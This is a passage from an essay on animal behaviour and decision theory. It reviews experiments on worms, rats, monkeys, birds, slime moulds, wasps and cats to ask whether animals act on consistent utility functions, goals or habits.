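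Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025), in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, varied the effort worms needed to get food. They treated bacteria with an antibiotic that makes the cells grow into long filaments. The filaments contained as much protein, fat and carbohydrate as normal bacteria, and worms pumped at the same rate when eating them. But worms raised on the filaments stored less fat, which suggests they got less food from each pump.

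The worms then had an hour in a T-shaped maze with normal bacteria in one arm and filaments in the other. At equal densities, about 55 of every 100 worms that reached food ended up on the normal bacteria. When the filaments were twice as dense, 58 or 59 of every 100 chose the filaments. At one and a half times the density the worms showed no clear preference, so the filaments, which were harder to eat, were worth about two thirds as much to them as normal bacteria. Millet and colleagues used this fraction to predict two new pairs of densities between which the worms should be indifferent, and the worms showed no significant preference in either. This tested the fraction on new cases, but finding no preference is weak evidence when even the preferences the worms did show were so small.

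Again the mechanism seems simple. The worms showed a preference only when they could come and go, because they left the filaments more often. When a poison trapped them in the first patch they reached, they showed no preference, so the two foods were equally attractive from a distance. Dopamine's role is less clear than in the learning experiment. Mutants without one dopamine receptor showed no significant preference for normal bacteria, but mutants with a defect in the same gene as Katzen and colleagues' poor learners did not differ significantly from ordinary worms.

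### Rats and monkeys

Other animals had passed similar tests long before. In the 1970s the economists John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and their colleagues gave rats a daily allowance of lever presses to use on root beer or Tom Collins mix. They varied how much of each drink a press delivered, and adjusted the allowance so that a rat could still get the amounts it had been drinking. The rats moved towards the drink that now took fewer presses for the same amount, as a consistent consumer would when prices change.

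Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, offered two rhesus monkeys pairs of bundles, each with set amounts of two drinks. They varied one amount until a monkey chose both bundles equally often, which showed how much of one drink it would give up for the other. For one monkey, an extra 0.1 ml of grape juice was worth about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice. In three kinds of transitivity test, an average of 0 to 13% of trials broke transitivity. Measures like Afriat's index, adapted to these choices, ranged from 0.83 to 1. Adding a third bundle did not change which bundle the monkeys chose most often.

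These percentages depend on treating a preference as a tendency. A monkey that takes the grape juice four times out of five prefers it on this definition, and the fifth choice counts as noise, whereas on the strict definition it would be a contradiction.

The monkeys were less consistent when choosing between gambles than between drinks. In *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys chose between gambles that tested the independence axiom, the condition that people break in Allais's example. They seldom reversed a preference, but the strength of their preferences changed substantially when it should have stayed the same. These changes were about as frequent and as large as those in people. A model in which the monkeys misjudge probabilities explained their choices better than expected utility did.

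### Preferences that run in a circle

*C. elegans* also provides some of the clearest evidence of inconsistency. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish and counted how many went to each of two attractive chemicals. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, which included different doses of seven chemicals and a blank. The worms were usually consistent. In more than 85% of comparisons, they went to whichever option was more attractive on its own. Of the 243 sets of three options that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% showed circular preferences, in which worms preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

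One of these circles was very reliable. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

A group can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of the worms rank three smells X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds will then prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. Iwanir and colleagues tested this explanation by collecting the few worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole instead of diacetyl and offering them the same choice again. If those worms had a stable preference for trimethylthiazole, they should have gone back to it, but most chose diacetyl.

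The circle seems to start in a single type of sensory neuron. When diacetyl filled the air of the dish, worms that normally approach trimethylthiazole moved away from it. Trimethylthiazole in the air had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor were still attracted to trimethylthiazole in diacetyl-filled air. In ordinary worms, diacetyl apparently weakens the neuron's response to trimethylthiazole, and other neurons then drive the worm away.

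The worm's values may be consistent, with diacetyl merely stopping it from smelling trimethylthiazole properly, as a green lamp might make a shopper pass over ripe fruit. The distinction between perceiving an option wrongly and valuing it inconsistently makes sense for a person, because she could learn about the lamp and correct for it. It is much harder to apply to a worm in which the same neuron detects the smell and promotes movement towards it. The experiments do not identify a separate place where the worm represents how much it values trimethylthiazole.

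Grey jays, which hoard food for the winter, gave a similar result. In 2001 the ecologist Thomas Waite let jays choose between raisins placed in tubes. To reach a larger reward, a bird had to go further in, which was presumably riskier. The jays preferred one raisin 28 cm inside a tube to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm. To be consistent, they should also have preferred the single raisin to the three, but they did not. The birds may have ignored small differences in the number of raisins and noticed large ones. Such a rule can seem sensible for each pair without producing a consistent ranking of all three options.

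### Options that nobody wants

Adding an unattractive option, which marketing researchers call a decoy, can also change a choice. If each option has a fixed value, adding a decoy should not reverse the order of the others.

In 2015 the biologists Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played recorded calls to female túngara frogs, which find mates by ear. The calls differed in how attractive they sounded and in how often they were repeated. Given two simulated males, A and B, the females favoured B. When Lea and Ryan added an inferior male, C, the females favoured A over B.

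The slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell with no neurons, does something similar. It spreads towards food and avoids light. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported in 2011 that it had no clear preference between a disc with 3% oatmeal in the dark and one with 5% oatmeal in the light. When they added a poor third disc, with 1% oatmeal in the dark, the slime mould favoured the 3% disc. This shift was inconsistent, although the slime mould's choices between pairs of options passed another test of consistency, transitivity.

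Decoys also change worms' choices. Iwanir and colleagues found that about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl when the third option was a blank. When trimethylthiazole replaced the blank, only about a tenth of the worms chose it, but diacetyl now attracted more than half of all the worms, about twice as many as isoamyl alcohol. Differences in taste between worms cannot explain this, because if each worm had a fixed ranking, a new option could take worms away from diacetyl but never send more to it.

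### Inconsistent or just less hungry?

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that some reports of irrational animals overlook changes in the animals' hunger. A diner may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. This isn't irrational, because she has eaten in the meantime. An experimenter can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, often many times. If the options contain different amounts of food, the animal may be hungrier in one part of the experiment than in another.

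They tested this on starlings. The birds chose between a large meal after a long delay and a small meal after a short one, with the same amount of food per second of waiting. A decoy gave half as much food per second. The decoy was either a fairly large meal or a small one, so birds that trained with the larger one ate more overall.

Six starlings that ate only what they earned were hungrier with the small decoy and tended to prefer the large meal more strongly (p = 0.06). The effect disappeared in six others that received extra food to make up the difference (p = 0.68). In a separate experiment without decoys, extra food alone changed the birds' preferences in the same way. When Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared choices with and without the decoy at the same level of food intake, they found no significant effect. The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a weak effect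 of the decoy itself, but they all suggest that food intake caused the shift.

The shift occurs because food is worth more to a bird with low reserves. Suppose the value of reserves is their square root. A bird with 1 unit can reach 4 units with the large meal or 2 with the small one, a difference in value of 2 − 1.41 = 0.59. For a bird that starts with 9 units, the difference is only √12 − √10 = 0.30. If birds choose the worse option more often when the difference in value is smaller, the well-fed bird will take the small meal more often. The two birds value the meals differently, but they have the same utility function over reserves.

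Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain an experiment in which grey jays' past choices affected their later ones. One group had collected about 62 raisins and the other about 25. The group with fewer was later more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins. Hunger might also explain the jays with circular preferences, since they could hoard more raisins from some pairs of tubes than from others, but testing this would need an experiment that equalised their hoards. In a hummingbird study, the decoy flowers supplied roughly a third less energy per second than the other two kinds, so birds that visited them may have been hungrier.

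The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara have extended this argument with mathematical models in which an animal's best choice depends on its reserves and on the food it can expect later. An animal repeatedly offered foods A and B can expect a different future from one repeatedly offered B and C, so the policy that best promotes survival and reproduction can produce circular preferences among the foods. Circular preferences that arise this way are evidence against a fixed value for each food, but not against a single utility function over the animal's whole situation.

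This reply can save the utility function only if evidence other than the puzzling choice shows that the animal's state has changed. The starling experiment provided such evidence, because the researchers specified the relevant state in advance and changed it directly. If the decoy had still worked in birds with equal intake, the result would have counted against the reply. Similarly, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues gave their monkeys 100 to 175 ml of grape juice before a test. The monkeys then gave up less blackcurrant juice for additional grape juice, as one would expect.

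The worms' circular preferences are harder to explain this way. Every worm had gone without food for 45 to 60 minutes, and the dishes contained smells but no food, so hunger can't have differed much between tests. The frogs didn't eat during their choices either. A third option might change what the animal knows rather than how hungry it is. For example, a female frog might learn something about the other males in the area from hearing a poor one. An experimenter could test this by changing what she hears on earlier nights. But if the only evidence for the change in knowledge is the reversal it is supposed to explain, a utility function can fit any result. Treating "trimethylthiazole when diacetyl is present" as a separate outcome, for instance, turns the function into a list of the worm's choices.

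Explaining an animal's choices by its state makes the utility function more complicated, even when the explanation is well supported. Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021), in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, found that the functions they fitted to macaques' choices stretched and shifted over several months as the usual size of the rewards changed. The monkeys adapted only partly, so older experiences still seemed to affect their choices. A single function for such a monkey would have to depend on the rewards it remembers as well as the juice on offer. This rules out a fixed value for each drink, but a utility function over world states is still possible because the monkey's memories are part of its present state.

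### How little a pass can show

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined consumers with no preferences, who split their budget between two goods at random. On average they spend half their money on each good. If the price of apples doubles, they buy half as many apples on average. The budget alone therefore makes their demand fall as the price rises, as sensible shoppers' demand would.

The average purchases of a large enough crowd of Becker's consumers would also pass GARP. Whatever the prices, the crowd spends half its money on apples and half on oranges, as would a person whose utility is the square root of apples times oranges. The crowd therefore has a utility function in the descriptive sense, although its members don't care what they buy.

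This matters for the worms because each faced only one budget, so no individual worm could contradict itself. The choices that passed GARP were averages over groups of 6 to 28 worms. The figures of 87% and 6% for random choice also assume a single random draw for each budget. Averages over many worms choosing at random would stay close to one half and pass more often than single draws.

The worms did not choose at random, however. A group of worms choosing at random would use half its pumps on the better food at every price, but these worms used a larger share on it as its relative price fell, and training increased that share. This is better evidence than the absence of GARP violations that they respond to the value of food. No choices can produce a contradiction between two budget lines that never cross, so passing the GARP test is weak evidence of consistency unless the lines cross often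 and in places where the animal might plausibly choose.

A stricter experiment would test each worm on many budgets, although the worm would become less hungry during the test. Even then, passing this test would show consistency only for choices between two species of bacteria, made through one way of steering. Katzen and colleagues note that their result may not apply to other parts of the worm's foraging, such as slowing down on food. Worms also leave food to look for mates, and sometimes cross a dangerous chemical barrier to reach a meal. A utility function for bacteria doesn't tell us how much food a worm would give up for a mate, or how much danger it would accept for either. To find evidence of an overall utility function, an experimenter would have to make food, mates and safety compete for the same budget and check whether the worm's rates of exchange between them are consistent.

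## Wasps and rats: goal or routine?

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks a burrow with food for young she will never meet. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to the burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside to inspect. Then she comes out, pulls the cricket in, lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and flies away. In a well-known story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection. The wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. When the experimenter moves the cricket again, she repeats the inspection. On one occasion this happened forty times.

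The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the wasp story for thirty years, partly to describe the fear that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously. A commenter on chaosmage's essay uses the story to argue that simple organisms follow fixed programs and have no utility functions.

If all wasps behaved as in the story, they would be a good example of behavior that serves a function without the animal representing a goal. Evolution selected the routine because it feeds larvae, but nothing inside the wasp would need to represent a larva or a full burrow. Each step would only have to trigger the next. Bringing a cricket to the entrance would trigger an inspection, and then finding the cricket still there would trigger pulling it in. An experimenter who moved the cricket would send the wasp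 back to an earlier step.

### What the wasps did

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to its source. Hofstadter and Dennett took it from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who told it in a 1963 book about the brain. Wooldridge's probable source was *The Science of Life*, a 1931 work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which credits the experiment to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. The same paragraph of that book also describes an American wasp that pulled her prey straight in after a few trials. Wooldridge left out both Fabre's name and the American wasp.

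Fabre's own results, published in 1879, were also mixed. The wasp that inspected forty times came from a colony where every wasp he tested was equally persistent. In a second colony of the same species, the wasps repeated the inspection a few times and then dragged the cricket in by its antennae. Fabre, who rejected evolution and believed instincts were fixed, treated these wasps as exceptions.

Several later researchers repeated the experiment, including the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, the ethologists Gerard Baerends and Walter Teschner, and the biologist Jane Brockmann.

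| Researcher | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Forty repeats in one colony, two or three in another |
| The Peckhams | One American *Sphex* | Four, four and seven repeats on three different days |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann | 31 great golden diggers | 12 wasps repeated all 15 times, and 10 broke out earlier |

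Five of Brockmann's other wasps gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Keijzer concludes that wasp behaviour is partly fixed and partly variable. He suggests that people still tell the story partly because it suits opposite views of the mind. Fabre used it to separate insects from humans, while Wooldridge used it to suggest that human intelligence is mechanical too.

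Repeating the inspection may also be useful. Some of Teschner's wasps needed to enter the burrow to turn round before they could drag the caterpillar in. Brockmann thought going back in helped prevent prey from getting stuck. Baerends found that inspections have lasting effects in a species that looks after several nests at once. When he changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial nest, the wasp adjusted how many she brought later, sometimes even the next day.

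But escaping from the loop does not prove that a wasp has a goal, because her urge to inspect may weaken with each repetition. Conversely, a wasp whose goal was a safe, well-stocked burrow might keep inspecting because a missing cricket could mean that a parasite was nearby. One of Teschner's wasps provides better evidence. Her burrow was on a steep slope, and six times she failed to catch hold of her caterpillar as she turned. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned. She changed her method to get the same result, as the definition of a goal requires, although this was only one wasp on one occasion.

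### Spoiling the reward

Instead of putting an obstacle between an animal and an outcome, researchers can change how much the animal wants the outcome. Psychologists do this with rats in a procedure called outcome devaluation:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat as much of it as it likes or by injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it eats.
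3. The rat gets another chance to press the lever, but no food arrives.

The last step has to be run without food. If pressing the lever still produced the spoiled food, the rat could learn from the bad taste to press less, even if it had never known what the lever did. Without food, it can learn to press less only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad.

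In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published the first experiment to show this effect. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then became ill after eating the pellets, while a second group ate the pellets and became ill at separate times. In the test without food, the first group pressed the lever less than the second. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

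*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) uses Dickinson's two criteria for goal-directed action in its experiments. The animal must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must decide whether to act based on how valuable the outcome is given its current needs and desires. The rats in the 1981 experiment seem to meet both criteria. This is evidence of a goal in something close to the internal sense, because the rats apparently represent the food and its value. It does not show that they have a utility function covering anything else.

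In 1982 Adams reported that practice could remove the effect. Making the pellets aversive reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. The well-practised rats had a habit, which is an action that a situation triggers because the action was rewarded before, regardless of what its outcome is worth now. Both groups had learned to press the same kind of lever for the same food, so watching them press would not have shown which group had a goal.

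### A value that outlasts the food

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained this difference in terms of two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores a number, called a cached value, for each action in each situation, based on how well the action has turned out before. A model-based learner uses a world model to predict what follows from each action, and calculates the action's value when it needs to choose.

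A simple version of the rat's task, which *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses in a simulation, shows why this matters. The rat has to press the lever and then go to the food tray, where it finds food worth 1. Going to the tray without pressing earns nothing, and neither does pressing without going to the tray. Suppose that a model-free rat starts with all its values at 0 and updates them by the rule

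new value = old value + ½ × (what followed − old value)

For going to the tray, "what followed" is the food, and for pressing, it is the value of going to the tray at that moment. After one successful round, going to the tray is worth 0.5 and pressing is still worth 0. After two rounds, the values are 0.75 and 0.25, and after three, 0.875 and 0.5. With enough practice, both approach 1.

The experimenter now spoils the food in another cage, so that it is worth −1. The rat hasn't pressed the lever since, so the cached value of pressing is still about 1. If grooming is worth 0.1, the model-free rat will press. A model-based rat predicts that pressing will produce food that is now worth −1. Its best option after pressing would be to leave the food alone, which is worth 0, so it grooms instead.

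If no food arrives in the test, the cached value of pressing gradually falls, and after seven unrewarded rounds it drops below the value of grooming. But it falls just as fast in a model-free rat whose food was never spoiled. This is why experimenters compare rats whose food was spoiled with rats whose food wasn't, rather than only checking whether a rat eventually stops pressing.

A cached value reflects how well an action has worked in the past, but not what the action achieved. Food is therefore not the model-free rat's goal when it presses the lever, even though it learned to press because of food. Butlin would still count such a rat as an agent with goals because of how it learned.

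Daw and colleagues propose that the brain contains both systems and relies on whichever has the more certain estimate. A new action starts out goal-directed because cached values are unreliable at first, taking many rounds to spread from the food back to the lever. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* adds the time that planning takes as a factor. Planning is worth the delay early on, but after a lot of practice, the habit system's quick answer is usually good enough.

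### Habits that fail to form

Practice does not always produce habits, however. In 1985 the psychologists Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes a more recent experiment, in which rats pressed a lever for alcohol. After at least 100 training sessions, they still pressed much less if they were allowed to drink alcohol before the test. As training went on, some rats became more sensitive to devaluation and others less.

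Dickinson had already argued that a rat forms a habit when it loses track of the connection between pressing and food, rather than after a certain number of presses. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely experiences what happens when it presses less. This also explains why habits should form more easily when food becomes available after random intervals, since pressing faster then earns little extra. But even this schedule doesn't reliably produce habits. In *Aberrant habit formation in the Sapap3-knockout mouse model of obsessive-compulsive disorder*, normal mice that trained on it while mildly hungry still pressed less after devaluation.

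Habits can also form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive within six. A clear signal to act may matter more in forming a habit than hundreds of repetitions.

Producing habits in people has been harder still. By 2018 only one experiment had shown that extra practice makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits in five experiments, including two attempts to repeat this one, and failed every time.

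In one of their experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would get no more shocks. The group with more training was no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. This experiment alone might have missed a habit, because 99 trials is little practice compared with a daily routine and the test had only nine trials. But the three-day snack experiment also failed to produce one.

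These failures also make it harder to interpret people who keep acting for a devalued outcome, as some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder do. Either strong habits or weak goal-directed control could make a person fail the test in this way, and de Wit and colleagues think weak control is the better explanation.

### Learning what a drink is worth

Even goal-directed rats do not always adjust their behavior when their needs change. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then let some of them eat freely before the test. The fed rats pressed as much as the hungry ones unless they had previously eaten the pellets while full. They had to learn from experience that the pellets were worth less on a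 full stomach. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning.

Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern with thirst. They let 32 rats taste a sweet or starchy solution, either when thirsty or after free access to water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for it while thirsty. Before the test without rewards, half of them could drink as much water as they wanted.

| State when first tasting the solution | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
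|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The groups were small and the results were noisy. The 40% group differed reliably from the other three combined, but the differences among those three could be due to chance. A second experiment with 36 rats is more convincing. Each rat pressed a lever for one solution and pulled a chain for another. It had previously tasted one of them when thirsty and the other when not. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they worked less for the solution they had tasted when not thirsty. A general loss of energy can't explain this, because it would have affected both actions.

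Rats also have to learn that a drink is worth more when they are thirsty. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained rats that were not thirsty to press a lever for a solution, then deprived some of them of water. While the lever delivered nothing, thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Once the lever delivered the solution again, the thirsty rats pressed much more whether or not they had that experience.

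These results are hard to reconcile with a standing utility function that assigns a value to each drink at each level of thirst. If a solution were worth 10 to a thirsty rat and 2 to a rat that wasn't thirsty, the rat should press less as soon as it had drunk enough water. Instead, the rat seems to learn these values one at a time, by tasting each drink in each state.

A defender of the standing function can reply that it assigns values to something more basic, such as the pleasure of drinking. On this view, the rat has a fixed desire for pleasure but doesn't know how pleasant this drink will be when it isn't thirsty. Tasting the drink changes the rat's beliefs but not its utility function, just as a person may need to try a heavy soup on a hot day to find out that she doesn't enjoy it.

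### Two values for the same sugar

This reply is less convincing when devaluing a reward has different effects on two actions that lead to it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence. Some pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and others did the reverse. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar water, half the rats received a lithium chloride injection immediately, and the others received it six hours later, too late to have the same effect on the sugar's value.

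In the next day's test, the rats with the immediate injection performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats had an immediate injection, and some tasted the sugar water again before the test. The extra taste reduced the first action without affecting the second. If the rats simply didn't know the new value, neither action should have changed, and if they did know it, both should have decreased.

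Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference to two processes. Actions close to the reward depend on learned associations between signals and the reward, which change as soon as illness follows the food. Earlier actions depend on the value the rat learns by tasting the food again after the illness. This may also explain why Rescorla's rats worked less for a food after a single illness, even though they had not tasted it again. They did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last action before the reward.

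A similar distinction may explain why rats in another experiment needed no new experience. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts Balleine and Dickinson's results with an experiment on rats that were short of salt for the first time. The rats immediately acted as if they knew very salty water would be satisfying, although they had tasted it only when they had enough salt. These rats were approaching a signal for salt water, whereas Balleine and Dickinson's rats were working to earn a reward.

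A single utility function would have to assign the sugar water the same value for both actions. We could make a function fit by scoring the actions themselves, but then it would be as trivial as the twitching robot's. So a rat can act for a goal even if no single value for that goal guides every step.

When a rat passes the devaluation test, the result shows only that one of its actions depends on how much it values one outcome. The same rat may build its nest by a fixed routine and run from a predator by reflex. If nest-building and running away also passed the test, each with its own outcome, the rat would have three goals, but not necessarily a single ranking of them.

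## Cats: is there one goal behind hunting and eating?

A cat crouching in front of a mouse may want this particular mouse, any food, relief from hunger, or the catching itself. A biologist might add that it hunts to leave offspring. These outcomes usually occur together, so to find out which one matters to the cat, someone has to create a situation in which some occur without the others.

| If the cat is after | Its mouse bolts and a slower one appears | Someone puts down a bowl of meat | A tube fills its stomach | It can no longer breed |
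|---|---|---|---|---|
| This mouse | Chases the first mouse | Keeps stalking | Keeps stalking | Keeps hunting |
| Food | Takes the slower one | Eats the meat | Still tries to eat | Keeps hunting |
| Relief of hunger | Takes the slower one | Eats the meat | Stops | Keeps hunting |
| The catching | Takes the slower one | Keeps stalking | Keeps stalking | Keeps hunting |
| Offspring | Takes the slower one | Eats the meat | Stops | Stops |

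Any two rows differ in at least one column, so every pair of candidate goals can be tested. The last column is the easiest to check. Neutered cats still hunt, so offspring don't explain what a cat is after when it hunts. They are part of the cat's design objective and explain why evolution produced cats that hunt. A mother cat may still have the narrower goal of feeding her current kittens, since she carries prey home to them.

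### Hunting without hunger

Paul Leyhausen, a German ethologist who studied cats for decades, thought that a cat has separate urges to stalk, catch, kill and eat, rather than a single motive for hunting. In his account, each urge weakens as the cat acts on it and recovers with time. If someone gives a cat one mouse after another, it eats the first few, then kills without eating, and later catches without killing. Towards the end it may lie in wait for a mouse across the room while others run past its paws. A wild cat has to stalk many times for each meal, so it makes sense that the urge to stalk lasts longest.

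A single utility function could produce the same sequence if each additional stalk, kill or meal were worth less than the last, just as each extra orange was worth less to the fruit shopper. But if the stalking itself matters to the cat, the function has to score histories rather than world states.

Cats also hunt things they can't eat, such as balls of paper. According to *A review of the development and functions of cat play* (Delgado and Hecht, 2019), Leyhausen thought that a cat knows a paper ball is not a mouse. If he was right, the cat isn't acting on a false belief, unlike the version of the blue-minimizing robot that shot at a hologram.

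Adamec (1976), in *The interaction of hunger and preying in the domestic cat*, tested whether hungry cats would interrupt a meal to hunt. Six cats went without food for 48 hours and then chose between pairs of six foods: beef, fish and chicken cat food, salmon, and freshly killed rats, either warm or cooled. On separate days, the cats were then given one of the foods 45 seconds before a live rat appeared. They stopped eating, travelled four feet, leapt off a shelf and killed the rat, then carried it back to the dish and resumed eating. The one exception was when the dish held the most preferred food. In most cases the cats left food that they liked better than rat.

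Adamec concluded that hunger strengthens an urge to hunt, and that this urge takes precedence over eating. The result counts against the idea that the cats wanted to relieve their hunger as quickly as possible, because then they should have kept eating. It is weaker evidence against food as the goal, because a cat that wanted as much food as possible should also have killed the rat first, before it could escape, and then returned to the dish. Adamec similarly suggests that evolution may have favoured this order because a cat that keeps hunting when it already has food can make several kills.

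A better test would take the dish away whenever the cat left it. If hungry cats still abandoned salmon to kill a rat they liked less, even after learning that they would lose the salmon, food alone could not explain their behaviour. However, the cats attacked and killed in the same way whichever food they had abandoned, and also when there was no food, which does fit Leyhausen's account.

Well-fed cats also hunt, but hungry cats take on larger prey and kill faster, according to WikiVet, a veterinary reference site. Upbringing also affects whether cats kill rats. Kuo (1930) raised 59 kittens under different conditions. Of the 21 that grew up seeing their mothers kill rats, 18 became rat killers, compared with 9 of the 20 that grew up alone and 3 of the 18 that grew up with a rat as a companion. Evolution therefore did not give all of these kittens the goal of killing rats.

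### What changes the number of mice on the doormat

A much larger experiment tested cats at home. In *Provision of High Meat Content Food and Object Play Reduce Predation*, Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues (2021) recruited owners in southwest England whose cats regularly brought home wild animals. The 12-week trial was completed by 219 households with 355 cats. Owners counted the prey before and after making one change, while a control group counted prey without making a change. The table gives the change in prey per cat relative to the control group and the earlier period.

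| What the owners did | All prey | Mammals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave grain-free food made mainly of meat | −36% | −33% | −44% |
| Played with the cat for 5 to 10 minutes a day | −25% | −35% | No clear effect |
| Served the usual dry food in a puzzle feeder | +33% | +49% | No clear effect |
| Fitted a brightly patterned collar cover | No clear effect | No clear effect | −42% |
| Fitted a bell | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

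The collar cover presumably worked by warning birds, so its effect is weak evidence about what cats want. The change of diet is better evidence. Some cats may hunt because their usual food lacks something they need, but Cecchetti and colleagues could not identify what was missing, because the new food differed from the old in several ways. The puzzle feeder may have left cats hungry or frustrated.

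Play reduced hunting even though it gave the cats no food, as we would expect if chasing a toy partly satisfied an urge to stalk and catch. Play might also have tired the cats or kept them near the house. The owners could count only what their cats brought home, so a cat that killed as often but left its prey outside would seem to have hunted less. Cecchetti and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that hunger makes cats play more as well as hunt more, even though play does nothing to relieve hunger.

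### Learning to open a door

Even if a cat wants food, it may not know which actions lead to food. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike published experiments in which he shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and put fish outside. A cat could open the door by, for example, pulling a loop of string or pressing a lever. At first it clawed and bit at everything until it happened to open the door. One cat took 160 seconds to escape from its box the first time, then 30, 90 and 60, and it took 7 seconds on the last of 24 trials.

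Thorndike thought a cat that suddenly understood the loop would have improved all at once, but his cats mostly improved gradually. He explained their progress by what became known as the law of effect: a response becomes more likely in a situation where it has had a satisfying result. This kind of learning resembles the habit system in rats.

In another box, he opened the door whenever the cat licked or scratched itself. The cats learned to do this too, although a lick can't move a door, and the lick gradually shrank to a token movement. The cats evidently didn't need to understand the mechanism, but they may still have been acting to get out, just as someone can switch on a lamp to get light without knowing anything about electricity. A better test would be to make the fish unattractive, as in the devaluation experiments with rats, and see whether the cats still hurried to reach it.

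Whitt, Douglas and colleagues (2009), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) do not show causal understanding*, gave 15 cats food that they could reach only by pulling a string. All the cats could pull in a single string with a treat on the end. When there were two parallel strings and only one had a treat, none consistently pulled the right one. Food may well have been the cats' goal in both cases, but they had a poor model of how to get it.

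In the 1930s and 1940s the psychologists Edwin Guthrie and George Horton filmed cats escaping from a box with a transparent wall. To open the door, a cat had to push an upright pole. *Cats in a puzzle box* (Guthrie and Horton, 1938) shows each cat settling into its own way of pushing it. The psychologists reportedly recorded at least 800 escapes. After forty trials, one cat usually got out within five seconds, according to Cinema Cats in *Cats in a Puzzle Box (1946)*.

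Guthrie's explanation was even simpler than Thorndike's. He thought that a cat repeats whatever it last did in the same situation, and that escaping only stops it from doing something else there afterwards. On this theory, the cat doesn't need a goal, and the reward doesn't strengthen anything.

*Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement* (Lewis, 2021) tests whether this simple mechanism can produce efficient behaviour in a computer model. A simulated cat moves around a cage of 20 by 20 squares, one of which lets it out. Each square stores the last move the cat made from it, and when the cat comes back, it repeats that move. This alone traps the cat in loops, so it makes a random move 5% of the time. The typical cat took about 19,000 moves to escape the first time and about 250 the twentieth time. The cat improves because each new move from a square replaces the one stored there,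 so the stored route to the exit contains no loops.

The shortest way out took 34 moves. To shorten the cats' routes, Lewis replaced the random moves with two rules. If a stored move would take the cat straight back to the square it came from, the cat usually replaces it with a random one. If the cat turns a corner, it usually swaps the two stored moves, so "east, south" becomes "south, east". The swaps eventually bring opposite moves next to each other, where the first rule can remove them. By the eleventh escape, the typical cat took the shortest route.

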